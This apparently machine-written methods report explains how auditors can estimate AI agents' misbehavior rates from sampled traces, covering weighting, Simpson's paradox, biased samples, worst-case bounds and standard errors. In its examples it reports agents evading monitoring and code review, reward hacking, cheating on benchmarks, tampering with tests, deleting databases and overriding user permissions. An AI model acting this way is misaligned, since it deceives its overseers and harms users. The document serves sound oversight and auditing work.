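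The separate rates for public and internal sessions are more informative than a single pooled rate, which depends on how many sessions of each kind are included. Public sessions have a 58% weight in the pooled 1.1% because they made up 58% of the sessions that the judge scored for evading monitoring. If Transluce had added 10,000 internal sessions instead of 3,671, with the same rate of evasion, the pooled rate would have been 0.6%. Nobody has shown that either mix matches the wider use of coding agents, so pooling doesn't give a better estimate of how often they evade monitoring in general.

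One user accounts for almost half of the severe monitor evasion cases behind the public rate, possibly because that user's sessions contained explicit rules about code review. Many other sessions had no review step for an agent to evade, so the rate among sessions that did have one must be higher than 1.9%. The published figures don't show how much higher.

Zhang also reports results by model but warns that comparisons between models are unreliable because each model worked on a different, non-random part of the data. A reliable comparison would require giving every model the same tasks.

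### Models that ran on different mixes

Suppose two models each complete 1,000 runs, but model X does mostly coding and model Y mostly customer service:

| Model | Coding | Customer service | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 36 of 900 (4.0%) | 2 of 100 (2.0%) | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) |
| Y | 10 of 200 (5.0%) | 20 of 800 (2.5%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |

X misbehaves less often than Y in both domains but more often overall, because X did most of its work in the domain where both models misbehave more. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

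Standardization removes the effect of the domain mix by applying the same shares to every model. With 80% coding and 20% customer service, the misbehavior rate is 3.6% for X and 4.5% for Y. With equal shares, the rates are 3.0% and 3.75%. X has the lower standardized rate under any shares because its rate is lower in both domains.

Standardization can't settle a comparison in which each model has the lower rate in a different domain, because the ranking depends on the mix of domains chosen. Suppose model Z misbehaves in 3% of coding runs and 5% of customer service runs. If 80% of runs are coding, Z has a lower overall rate than X (3.4% against 3.6%), but with equal shares it has a higher one (4.0% against 3.0%). Z is the better choice only for a customer whose work is more than 75% coding.

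Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, found a real reversal in 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents. A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, which the project's maintainers can merge or reject. The researchers measured how often maintainers merged the requests, but the arithmetic is the same as for misbehavior. Maintainers merged 53.8% of the requests that credited a co-author, who was usually human, and 79.8% of those that didn't. Human involvement appeared to do harm. Within most of the agents, the difference ran the other way:

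| Agent | Share of all requests | Requests with a co-author | Merged with a co-author | Merged without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 64.9% | 1.2% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Copilot | 14.8% | 89.4% | 47.4% | 6.2% |
| Devin | 14.4% | 95.9% | 55.1% | 21.6% |
| Cursor | 4.6% | 69.8% | 66.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Code | 1.4% | 76.7% | 60.2% | 55.1% |

Codex produced almost two thirds of the requests, had a high merge rate and almost never credited a co-author, so it dominated the group without co-authors. Weighting the agents in both groups by their share of all requests gives a merge rate of 69.6% with a co-author and 61.2% without, which changes the gap from minus 26 points to plus 8. But this gives 65% of the weight in the co-authored group to about 260 Codex requests, and Codex often listed itself as the co-author.

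Even the differences within agents mostly disappeared when the researchers compared more similar requests. Comparing requests within the same project reduced Devin's gap from 33.5 points to 1.6. For Copilot, more than half of the requests without a co-author were drafts marked as work in progress, which maintainers had little reason to merge. Comparing only requests with several commits (saved sets of changes) within the same project left Copilot with a gap of 4.8 points, small enough to be due to chance. But only 38 of Copilot's requests without a co-author had several commits, so a moderate effect is still possible. Standardizing for one characteristic doesn't correct for others, and these may account for a remaining difference.

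The mix of tasks doesn't always affect the overall rate much. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied 7,156 pull requests from the same collection and found that maintainers accepted 82.1% of documentation changes but only 66.1% of new features. Documentation made up between 8.6% and 16.9% of each agent's requests. If an agent at the bottom of that range moved to the top by replacing new features with documentation, its acceptance rate would rise by only about 1.3 points, compared with the overall gap of 16.3 points between Codex and Devin.

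Devin had a higher acceptance rate than Codex for changes to tests (64.7% against 59.6%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Pinna and colleagues recommend that studies report each agent's mix of tasks alongside its overall rate, which lets readers do this kind of check themselves.

### Conditions for changing the shares

An auditor can estimate the misbehavior rate in a deployment from benchmark runs by standardization, which weights the benchmark's rate in each domain by that domain's share of the deployment. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives two conditions for this kind of reweighting. The original data must cover every group in the new population, and outcomes within each group must follow the same pattern in both.

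SWE-bench does not meet the first condition for the traffic that Shi and colleagues collected. Every labeled SWE-bench task was programming, but 47% of their labeled coding traces were other kinds of work, such as looking up information. Reweighting SWE-bench runs cannot show how agents behave in that 47%.

The second condition is harder to check, because two sets of tasks can share a label and still produce very different behavior. Both of METR's task sets could be called "coding", but o3's reward-hacking rate was more than 40 times higher on one than on the other. Dividing tasks into finer groups helps, but an auditor can test the condition only by reading some traces from the new population.

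### Weights for two characteristics at once

Samples are often unbalanced in more than one way. In a study of security flaws in agent skills, Liu and colleagues drew half of their 1,218 skills from each of two online marketplaces, although one marketplace had supplied 64.4% of the full collection. They also set the share of skills with executable scripts at 40%, compared with 11.5% in the collection. The study measured flaws in software packages, not agent misbehavior in traces, but an audit of traces that oversamples by both domain and outcome also needs weights that correct for both.

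The researchers gave each skill one weight for its marketplace and another for whether it had scripts, then multiplied the two. A skill with scripts from the larger marketplace got a weight of 1.29 × 0.29 = 0.37, while one without scripts got 1.29 × 1.48 = 1.91. Weighting reduced the share of flawed skills from 38.7% to 27.3%. An automated scan of all 31,132 skills had found flaws in 26.1%.

Multiplying is a shortcut. If P is a group's share of the population and Q is its share of the sample, the two calculations are:

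joint weight = P(marketplace and scripts) / Q(marketplace and scripts)

multiplied weight = P(marketplace)/Q(marketplace) × P(scripts)/Q(scripts)

The two agree if, within both the population and the sample, scripts are equally common in the two marketplaces. Otherwise they agree only if marketplace and scripts are related in exactly the same way in the sample as in the population.

The overall shares in the next table come from the study, but the other figures are invented. Scripts are much more common in the larger marketplace, but 40% of the skills sampled from each marketplace have them.

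| Group | Actual share | Share under multiplied weights | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger marketplace, scripts | 10.5% | 7.4% | 35% |
| Larger marketplace, no scripts | 53.9% | 57.0% | 22% |
| Smaller marketplace, scripts | 1.0% | 4.1% | 60% |
| Smaller marketplace, no scripts | 34.6% | 31.5% | 28% |

The true rate here is 25.8%, and the multiplied weights give 26.4%. The error is small even though the smaller marketplace's skills with scripts count four times as much as they should. The error would be zero if scripts raised the flaw rate by the same number of points in both marketplaces.

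Dependence between marketplace and scripts within the sample can cause larger errors. Suppose that, of every 100 sampled skills, the larger marketplace supplies 30 with scripts and 20 without, and the smaller one supplies 10 with scripts and 40 without. The multiplied weights then give the larger marketplace 52.7% of the total instead of 64.4%. An auditor can detect this by adding up the weights for each marketplace, and can correct the totals by raking. Joint weights are better still when counts exist for all four groups. Liu and colleagues could have counted them because they had the full collection.

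A more serious problem is that the sample contains too many flawed skills. The full scan found flaws in 40.6% of skills with scripts and 24.2% of those without, so a sample in which 40% of skills have scripts should contain about 30.8% flawed skills. The actual figure was 38.7%, and the gap is too large to be chance in a sample of this size. Differences between the marketplaces could explain it only if their flaw rates differed by about 55 percentage points.

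The more likely cause is the extra examples of rare flaws mentioned earlier. By including them, the researchers selected the sample partly on what they were measuring. Neither weight corrects for that, so the fact that 27.3% is close to the full scan's 26.1% is weak evidence that the weights were right.

Shi and colleagues chose 300 candidate tasks for the Trace2Eval benchmark to match real traffic on six characteristics, including the type of task and the user's role, but they set the targets for each characteristic separately. The candidates could therefore contain the right share of bug fixes and the right share of professional developers, but the wrong share of professional developers fixing bugs. If agents misbehave mainly in one such combination, a misbehavior rate measured on these tasks could be wrong even though each characteristic matches real traffic.

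Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, chose not to calculate an estimate when they lacked the shares it required. They studied how coding agents use documents in 557 sessions from SWE-chat. Their sample was stratified by agent and by session length, and it included extra sessions from less common agents. They wanted to know how much of this activity involved documents meant for agents, such as instruction files and the agents' own notes. They gave the answer under three weightings:

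| Share involving documents for agents | Every event equal | Every session equal | Agents weighted to the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activity | 60.5% | 54.7% | 55.1% |
| Reading and searching | 57.4% | 50.5% | 50.1% |
| Writing and editing | 63.7% | 67.1% | 66.3% |

Counting every session equally removes the extra influence of long sessions, much as averaging by task removes the extra influence of tasks with many runs. The third weighting restores each agent's actual share, including 83.8% for Claude Code. The choice of weighting affects one of the study's conclusions. Documents for agents make up a clear majority of reading and searching under the first weighting, but about half under the other two.

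Gao and Chen did not produce a fourth estimate, correcting for agent and session length together, because the dataset's published index does not show how many sessions fall into each length band. Without those totals, they could not have used multiplied weights or raking either. The missing totals would matter in a misbehavior audit with the same design, because a long session gives an agent more chances to misbehave. Auditors who draw their own samples can avoid this problem by recording the number of traces in every combination of strata before they start reading.

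## Samples whose selection probabilities are zero or unknown

Design weights require every run to have a known, nonzero chance of selection, and many samples of agent traces don't meet that requirement. If a logging system deletes a trace, its chance of selection is zero. If an engineer saves a trace because it looks odd, or fills a quota with convenient runs, the chance is unknown. The saved traces can still prove that a behavior occurs, but to estimate its rate, the auditor needs more information, or assumptions, about the runs that nobody read.

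### Traces chosen because they looked suspicious

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 traces from 15 agent benchmarks. In their method, HackDetect, a language model checks whether the benchmark left a shortcut open, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. A trace is positive if its score overstates the agent's ability. This can happen without misbehavior. For example, a faulty grader gave one agent full marks for an empty submission.

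| Benchmark | Traces audited | Positive traces |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science (passing runs only) | 494 | 331 (67.0%) |
| AutoLab | 36 | 24 (66.7%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (suspicious traces) | 106 | 23 (21.7%) |
| SWE-bench Pro (suspicious traces) | 130 | 14 (10.8%) |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (suspicious traces) | 85 | 8 (9.4%) |
| Terminal-Bench (suspicious traces) | 52 | 4 (7.7%) |
| WildClawBench (suspicious traces) | 105 | 6 (5.7%) |
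| Nine other sets of traces | 1,377 | 21 (0% to 9.5%) |

Shao and colleagues warn that the five suspicious subsets can't be used to estimate rates for whole benchmarks. Suppose the 106 suspicious traces from SWE-bench Verified came from 1,000 runs. The true rate would be 2.3% if the other 894 runs were all clean, and 6.8% if 5% of them were positive. There is no way to tell from the audited traces which case is true, and both rates are far below the 21.7% found among the suspicious traces.

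The auditor could fix this by also reading a random 100 of the 894 unsuspicious runs. Each suspicious run would then have a weight of 1, and each of the 100 a weight of 8.94. If two of the 100 were positive, the estimate would be 23 + 17.9 = 40.9 positive runs, or 4.1%.

The Frontier Science figure covers only the 494 passing runs out of 960, and its 331 positive traces are 34.5% of all runs. HackDetect requires that the grader gave credit, which rules out most failed runs. But an agent can copy a published solution and still fail. If every failed run had relied on a shortcut, 83.0% of all runs would have done so.

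### Searches for violations

A directed search tries to find as many violations as possible instead of sampling traces. Stein, Brown and colleagues built a search system called Meerkat in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*. Meerkat first groups similar traces into clusters. An AI agent then receives the traces, the clusters and a written description of the forbidden conduct, and decides which clusters to examine more closely.

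On CyBench, a set of cybersecurity puzzles, Meerkat found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%), about four times as much as earlier audits had estimated. The researchers confirmed the cases by hand. If they were right about all 16, at least 3.4% of those runs involved cheating, but the search alone gives no useful upper limit because nobody knows how many cases it missed.

The number of cases found also depends on how thorough the search is. In one hard test, Stein and colleagues hid six traces from a hacking campaign in a collection of about 600. Meerkat ranked the harmful traces better than chance in 10% of attempts with the least reasoning, and in 50% with 13 times as much. Comparing the number of violations found for two agents is therefore misleading if one agent's traces were searched more thoroughly.

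A search can still find misbehavior that a random sample would almost certainly miss. Each of the six traces looked fairly harmless alone, and an auditor could see the campaign only by considering them together. A random sample of 60 traces from 600 would contain all six less than once in a million draws.

To estimate what a search missed, auditors can read a random sample of the traces it did not flag. If they read 100 of the 448 unflagged CyBench runs and found one more case, they would estimate that the search missed about 4.5 cases. Adding the 16 already found would give 20.5 cases, or 4.4% of all runs.

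Another method estimates the total number of cases from the overlap between two searches. If the searches find n₁ and n₂ cases, with m in common, the estimate is n₁ × n₂/m. METR's two searches for cheating by Claude 3.5 Sonnet found three and four cases, with two in common, which gives an estimate of six. The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that all cases are equally easy to find. In practice, both searches tend to find the most blatant cases, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

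### Public incident reports

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. The project collected public posts from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News and used a language model to classify them. It published only those classified with at least 90% confidence and describes them as unverified.

For an incident to appear in the collection, a user must notice it and post about it on one of the chosen sites, and the classifier must recognize it. The chance of this varies by behavior, partly because users are more likely to notice a deleted database than an altered test. The collection has 622 reports of destructive actions and 45 of test tampering. If it included one in 100 destructive actions but only one in 10,000 cases of tampering, tampering would be about seven times as common as destructive actions.

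The project's essay, also titled *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, describes the collection as over three thousand examples of reward hacking. The website gives that label to only 217 of them (6.0%). The essay uses the term more broadly, to include agents that override a user's permissions to finish a task. It also predicts that these problems will become more common and more severe without fixes. A rise in the number of reports would not be enough to confirm this prediction, because reports would also increase if more people used agents.

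Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, compiled 487 records of public disclosures about agents. They say that none of their counts estimates how often incidents happen, and their results show why. The share of records involving real harm depends heavily on how an event became public:

| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 (84%) |
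| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |
| All | 487 | 184 (38%) |

If researchers had disclosed twice as many vulnerabilities, with the same share causing harm, the overall figure would have fallen to 27% without any change in the agents. Individual publishers also have a large influence. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved real harm, but the share rises to 40% when the ten largest sources are excluded.

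Kumar and colleagues did not sample the registry's sources at random, so they reject using the overlap between sources to estimate how many incidents are missing, as the two-search formula does.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists only 44 cases because it is limited to those in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. The totals of 44, 487 and 3,607 differ mainly because the rules for inclusion differ.

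Incident collections are more useful for finding gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a suite of 1,054 security tests. Every test involves an attacker, but 92 of the registry's records describe failures without one.

### Missing, long and deleted traces

Auditors often leave out traces that are too long to read. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied failed runs from two public collections and excluded seven traces longer than 200,000 characters. This removed one of 184 runs from the larger collection but six of 19 from the smaller one. The researchers note that their results from the smaller collection lean toward short traces. A misbehavior audit with the same cutoff could badly understate the rate if agents misbehave more often in long runs.

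Discarding crashed runs can also remove a lot of data. Wang and colleagues scanned the text of all the runs in the larger collection. They found that in 26 of 58 failed runs by one agent system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then submitted an answer that no agent wrote.

Companies may also delete most traces before an audit begins, to save on storage. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*, part of the documentation for a widely used set of logging tools, describes two approaches. Head sampling selects traces as early as possible, usually by keeping a fixed percentage at random. Tail sampling selects them after most or all of each trace is available, so it can keep every trace that contains an error and a small share of the others.

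Suppose such a system stores all 2,400 failed runs in the example archive and a random 5% of the 7,600 successful ones, or 380 runs. On average, 287 of the 2,780 stored runs would contain misbehavior, for a raw rate of 10.3%. An auditor who knows the rule can correct this by counting each failed run once and each successful run 20 times, which gives 280 + 7 × 20 = 420 misbehaving runs, or 4.2% of the archive.

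A real logging system might miss some failed runs, because it typically checks for software errors and an agent that falsely reports success may not trigger one. The auditor needs to base the weights on the rule the system applied, not on whether the agent completed its task.

OpenTelemetry's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026) supports many rules for keeping traces, and only some of them allow weighting:

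| Rule | Chance of keeping a trace | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every trace with an error | 1 | 1 |
| Keep a random 5% of other traces | 0.05 | 20 |
| Keep traces up to a limit on bytes per second | Depends on traffic and trace size | Usually unknown |
| Drop traces above a maximum size | 0 | None |

When several rules apply to a trace, its weight depends on all of them. Suppose the system keeps a random 5% of traces and also every trace longer than ten minutes. A long trace has a weight of 1, even if the random rule also selected it, because it was certain to be kept.

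Auditors can avoid reconstructing these rules if the system records each trace's probability. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState* defines an "adjusted count", which is the same thing as a design weight. The system stores a threshold T between 0 and 2⁵⁶, and OpenTelemetry's *TraceState Handling* gives the conversion:

adjusted count = 2⁵⁶ / (2⁵⁶ − T)

If the threshold T is three quarters of 2⁵⁶, the system keeps 25% of traces, and each kept trace counts as four. The specification does not allow a probability of zero, and it requires the system to erase the threshold when the probability is unknown, so an auditor who finds no threshold should not assume a weight of 1.

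OpenTelemetry's *Tail Sampling Processor* has an experimental option that records the combined effect of all the matching rules. The processor also counts the traces it dropped for being too large. That count is enough to calculate worst-case bounds on the misbehavior rate, even though it doesn't show what the dropped traces contained.

### Worst-case bounds

Worst-case bounds show which rates are possible without any assumption about the missing traces. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, apply them to people who don't respond to election polls. If u is the share of runs that nobody could observe and r is the rate among the others, then:

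lowest possible rate = (1 − u) × r

highest possible rate = (1 − u) × r + u

The lower bound assumes that none of the missing runs misbehaved, and the upper bound assumes that all of them did. The gap between the bounds is always u. With an observed rate of 4%, the bounds are:

| Missing runs | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.96% | 4.96% |
| 5% | 3.8% | 8.8% |
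| 10% | 3.6% | 13.6% |
| 30% | 2.8% | 32.8% |

Since misbehavior is rare, the true rate could be much further above the rate in the available runs than below it. If 10% of runs are missing, they could contain more misbehavior than all the others combined. Reading more of the available traces gives a more precise estimate of their misbehavior rate, r, but doesn't narrow the bounds on the true rate.

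For election polls, the bounds are so wide that they are almost uninformative. Dominitz and Manski discuss a 2024 poll in which pollsters called more than 113,000 people and 1,532 responded. The published margin of error was 2.8 percentage points. Their formula, which also allows for the worst case among people who didn't respond, gives a margin of about 49 points. Audits can usually get much narrower bounds, because most of the traces still exist.

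Dominitz and Manski recommend reporting the midpoint of the bounds, because that minimizes the largest possible error. With 10% of runs missing, the midpoint is 8.6%, which is at most 5 points from the truth, while an estimate of 4% could be 9.6 points too low. But using the midpoint gives equal weight to misbehavior rates of 100% and zero among the missing runs. Most auditors would do better to report the bounds.

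Auditors can narrow the bounds with an assumption that readers can judge. For example, if they assume that the missing runs misbehave at most five times as often as the observed ones, the upper bound falls from 13.6% to 5.6%. An auditor who can recover some of the missing traces should read a random sample of them. If 3 of 50 contain misbehavior, the estimated overall rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 6%, or 4.2%.

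### Modeled selection probabilities

If every trace had some chance of selection but nobody recorded it, the auditor can estimate that chance by comparing the selected traces with an index of all runs. Suppose engineers have saved 300 traces from 10,000 runs. The index shows that they saved 200 of the 1,000 long runs and 100 of the 9,000 short ones:

| Length | Runs | Traces saved | Misbehaving traces | Estimated weight | Runs represented |
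|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 1,000 | 200 | 40 | 5 | 200 |
| Short | 9,000 | 100 | 5 | 90 | 450 |
| All | 10,000 | 300 | 45 | | 650 |

The raw rate is 15%, and the weighted rate is 6.5%. When the weights depend on other characteristics besides length, statisticians usually estimate them with a regression or a machine learning model.

The 6.5% is correct only if the engineers were no more likely to save a misbehaving run than another run of the same length. *Adjusted Logistic Propensity Weighting Methods for Population Inference* (2020) makes the equivalent assumption for medical volunteers, that participation is unrelated to the outcome once the model accounts for their known characteristics. The assumption is implausible for engineers who save traces because something looks wrong.

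The auditor can check how much the assumption matters. If s is the misbehavior rate among the saved traces in a group, and engineers were k times as likely to save a misbehaving run as a clean one, the true rate in that group is:

true rate = s / (s + k × (1 − s))

With k = 2, the rate falls from 20% to 11.1% for long runs and from 5% to 2.6% for short ones. The overall rate falls to 3.4%, about half the original estimate. The saved traces and the index aren't enough to determine whether k is 1 or 2. *Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) addresses this harder case, in which selection depends on the outcome.

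*Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting* (2025) also assumes that selections are independent once the model accounts for the known characteristics. If they aren't, the standard methods for calculating uncertainty will fail. For example, when an engineer saves 30 traces from one incident, those traces are closer to one independent selection than to 30.

### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

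An auditor can also model the misbehavior instead of the selection. In multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP), the auditor first fits a model that predicts the misbehavior rate for each combination of characteristics, such as domain, outcome and month. The auditor then weights each prediction by the number of runs with that combination, as in ordinary post-stratification.

The multilevel part makes it possible to use many small groups. It pulls each group's estimate toward the rates of similar groups, and pulls harder when the group has few traces. A simplified version is:

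group estimate = (misbehaving traces + c × average rate) / (traces + c)

Here c controls how much weight the average gets. Suppose the average rate is 4% and c is 20. A group with one misbehaving trace out of two gets an estimate of 8.2% instead of 50%. A group with 20 out of 200 gets 9.5%, close to its own rate of 10%. In a full model, the data determine how much weight the average gets, and the average itself depends on the group's characteristics.

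Like ordinary post-stratification, MRP can't correct for biased selection within a group. It also gives estimates for groups with no traces, which can be dangerous. For example, if the misbehavior rate doubles each time the length of a run doubles, the regression could predict the rate for deleted traces longer than any that remain, but the auditor would have no way to check that prediction.

### Design-based and model-based inference

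Statisticians disagree about how much to rely on such models. Design-based inference treats the archive as fixed, so the only randomness comes from the auditor's random draw of traces. In model-based inference, the agents' behavior is also random, and the auditor describes it with a model.

Design-based statisticians can point out that the auditor controls the draw and knows its probabilities exactly, so the estimate is unbiased even if the auditor badly misunderstands why agents misbehave. This is valuable when a new model may cheat in new ways. Wu (2022), in *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples*, describes design-based inference as a success of the past 80 years and expects it to remain important. Samples collected without a random draw have no selection probabilities by definition, as Pfeffermann and Sverchkov note in *Use of nonprobability samples for official statistics,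 state of the art*. Any probability assigned to them later comes from a model.

Model-based statisticians can reply that real samples rarely match their designs, because some people don't answer surveys and logging systems lose traces. An auditor who ignores a missing 10% of runs assumes that the missing runs are like the rest, which is also a model, and often a poor one. Weights can also make estimates very unstable. *Robust Model-based Inference for Non-Probability Samples* (2022) makes this point about estimated weights in small samples and proposes a fully model-based method instead. Predicting how an agent will behave next month also requires a model, because no one can draw a random sample of runs that haven't happened yet.

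The two approaches can be combined. The auditor uses a model to predict misbehavior in every run, then uses a weighted sample to correct the prediction:

estimated total = sum of predictions for all runs + weighted sum of (actual − predicted) in the sample

Suppose a monitor predicts 500 misbehaving runs in the example archive. In a random sample of 400 runs, it predicts 20 and the auditor finds 17, so it overcounts by 3. Each sampled run represents 25 in the archive, so the auditor subtracts 75 from 500 and estimates 425 misbehaving runs, or 4.25%. If the selection probabilities are known, this estimate is unbiased however poor the monitor is, as long as the auditor did not build the monitor from the same sample. If the probabilities are themselves estimated, the result is approximately unbiased when either the selection model or the misbehavior model (here, the monitor) is right, so statisticians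 call the method doubly robust.

The correction can't help with deleted traces, because they can't enter the sample. An auditor who uses a model to estimate the misbehavior rate among deleted traces should report the worst-case bounds next to the result, so readers can see how much of the estimate depends on the model.

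## Standard errors and confidence intervals for a weighted rate

An auditor who knows every trace's chance of selection can also estimate how far the weighted rate is likely to be from the true one. The usual measure is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the estimates that repeated samples of the same design would give. The textbook formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), assumes a simple random sample, so it is often wrong for an audit. Sampling successes and failures separately can make the true standard error somewhat smaller than the formula gives, while reading many runs of a few tasks can make it several times larger.

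### Variance of a stratified sample

When an auditor samples each stratum separately, the errors in the strata are independent and their variances add up:

variance = Σ W² × (1 − n/N) × s²/n, summed over the strata

W is the stratum's share of all runs, N is its number of runs, and n is the number of traces read from it. s² is the variance of the labels on those traces and equals p(1 − p) × n/(n − 1), where p is the misbehavior rate among them. The factor (1 − n/N) is the finite-population correction, which falls to zero when the auditor reads every trace in the stratum.

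The worked sample of 200 successful and 200 failed runs, whose weighted rate was 4.28%, gives these figures:

| Outcome | W | 1 − n/N | Rate in sample | s² | Variance (squared percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 0.76 | 0.974 | 2.0% | 0.0197 | 0.554 |
| Failed | 0.24 | 0.917 | 11.5% | 0.1023 | 0.270 |
| All | | | | | 0.824 |

The standard error is √0.824, or 0.91 percentage points. A simple random sample of 400 traces with the same rate would have a standard error of 0.99 points. The design effect is therefore 0.84, and the 400 traces give about the same precision as a simple random sample of 480. Successful runs contribute two thirds of the variance, although they rarely misbehave, because each sampled success represents 38 runs.

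The usual 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 2.5% to 6.1%. The standard error should include the finite-population correction only if the claim is about the 10,000 archived runs. For a claim about the agents' future behavior, the auditor should drop the correction, which raises the standard error to 0.93 percentage points.

Dagdoug and Haziza give a general formula for any random design. It uses πₖₗ, the chance that runs k and l both enter the sample:

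variance = (1/N²) × Σ Σ (πₖₗ − πₖπₗ) × (yₖ/πₖ) × (yₗ/πₗ), summed over all pairs in the frame

To estimate this from a sample, the auditor divides each term by πₖₗ, so every pair of runs must have some chance of being sampled together. Taking every 25th trace on a list fails this condition because two neighboring traces can never both be sampled. With a random starting point, the estimated rate is still unbiased, but no unbiased estimate of its variance exists. People often treat such a sample as random, but the resulting variance estimate could be badly wrong if the list held 25 consecutive runs of each task, since the auditor would then read the same run number from every task.

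The same review shows how a monitor's predictions can reduce the variance. In the earlier example, a monitor flagged 20 of 400 randomly drawn runs and the auditor found misbehavior in 17. If 14 runs were in both groups, the monitor raised six false alarms and missed three cases. Only these nine mistakes contribute to the variance of the corrected estimate. Its standard error is 0.73 points, compared with 0.99 for the auditor's labels alone. A monitor that made more than about 17 mistakes would have made the estimate less precise than the labels alone.

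The nine mistakes must come from traces that the monitor was not trained on. A monitor trained on the sampled traces will look more accurate on them than on other traces, and the standard error will be too small. Dagdoug and Haziza recommend cross-fitting, in which the auditor trains the monitor on one part of the sample, measures its mistakes on the other, and then swaps the two parts.

### Intervals for small counts

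The plus-or-minus interval assumes the estimates are normally distributed, which is doubtful when four flagged successes provide over a third of the weighted total. For the successful runs alone, with 4 of 200 flagged, the normal method gives an interval of 0.1% to 3.9%, which is too low at both ends compared with about 0.5% to 5.0% by the exact binomial method.

A simple improvement is to calculate the interval on the logit scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), and convert the endpoints back to percentages. For the weighted rate of 4.28%, this gives 2.8% to 6.5%, compared with 2.5% to 6.1% for the normal interval. The logit interval also stays above zero, whereas the normal interval extends below it when misbehavior is rare enough.

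### Kish's formula

Auditors who have the weights but not the strata may use a shortcut associated with the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

design effect = n × Σw² / (Σw)²

For the worked sample, Kish's formula gives 400 × (200 × 38² + 200 × 12²)/10,000², or 1.27. The effective sample size would then be about 315 and the standard error 1.12 points. The formula therefore makes the half-and-half design look worse than a plain random draw, although the design is actually better.

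Kish's formula measures the increase in variance from unequal weights when the weights are unrelated to the outcome. If successful and failed runs both misbehaved at 4.2%, sampling failures more heavily would not make the estimate more precise, and the design effect would be exactly 1.27. In the archive, failed runs misbehave far more often, so their labels vary more, and reading extra failures improves precision. The formula leaves out this improvement.

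Kish's formula can also understate the design effect. The agent from the section on quotas games the tests in 10% of its successes and 1% of its failures, so its labels vary most among the successes, which the half-and-half sample draws at a lower rate than failures. If the agent fails in 24% of runs, the actual design effect is about 1.5, but Kish's formula still gives 1.27 because it uses only the weights.

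The formula is appropriate when weights differ for reasons unrelated to behavior, and it is also useful for spotting an extreme design. For the sample of 380 failures and 20 successes, it gives an effective size of 34. The actual effective size is about 72, which is still small for 400 traces. An auditor who has the labels for each stratum should use the stratified formula instead.

### The best split between strata

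The stratified formula also shows how to divide a fixed number of traces between strata. Let S be the standard deviation of the labels in a stratum, √(p(1 − p)). Reading one more trace from the stratum reduces the variance by about W²S²/n². If that reduction were larger for failures than for successes, the auditor could lower the variance by reading one more failure and one fewer success. The variance is therefore lowest when the reductions are equal, which requires n to be proportional to W × S.

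This rule is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician whose 1934 paper made the case for random sampling. In the example archive, W × S is 0.76 × 0.134 = 0.102 for successes and 0.24 × 0.321 = 0.077 for failures. The best sample has 57% successes and 43% failures:

| Successes read | Failures read | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 304 | 96 | 0.96 points |
| 228 | 172 | 0.87 points |
| 200 | 200 | 0.88 points |
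| 100 | 300 | 1.10 points |
| 20 | 380 | 2.31 points |

These standard errors use the archive's true rates, so the half-and-half figure differs slightly from the 0.91 estimated from one sample. The first row uses the archive's own proportions.

The standard error changes little near the best split, so an auditor who doesn't know the rates in advance can estimate them from a small pilot sample with almost no loss of precision. Misbehavior is more than six times as common in failures as in successes here, but the best design samples failures at only 2.4 times the rate. This is because the best sampling rate is proportional to S, which grows roughly with the square root of p when p is small. Auditors who choose the split by intuition will tend to read too many failures.

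The best split depends on the goal. To compare failures with successes as precisely as possible, the auditor should ignore W and read a sample with about 70% failures. To estimate the overall gaming rate for the agent that games the tests mostly when it succeeds, the auditor should read a sample with only about 9% failures. No single split is best for an audit that measures both gaming and false claims, but a roughly even split may be a reasonable compromise.

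### Runs of the same task

The information added by extra runs of a task depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the correlation between the labels of two runs of the same task. It is 0 if every task has the same misbehavior rate, and 1 if the agent always misbehaves on some tasks and never on the others. For a yes-or-no label, ρ equals the variance of the tasks' rates divided by p(1 − p).

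Suppose the auditor draws tasks at random and reads m runs of each. If each label has variance σ², the average of the m labels for one task has this variance:

(σ²/m²) × (m + m(m − 1)ρ) = (σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With independent runs, it would be σ²/m. The design effect from clustering is therefore 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The next table shows the effective size of a sample of 400 traces:

| Tasks | Traces per task | ρ = 0.03 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
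|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 80 | 5 | 357 | 222 | 133 |
| 20 | 20 | 255 | 83 | 38 |

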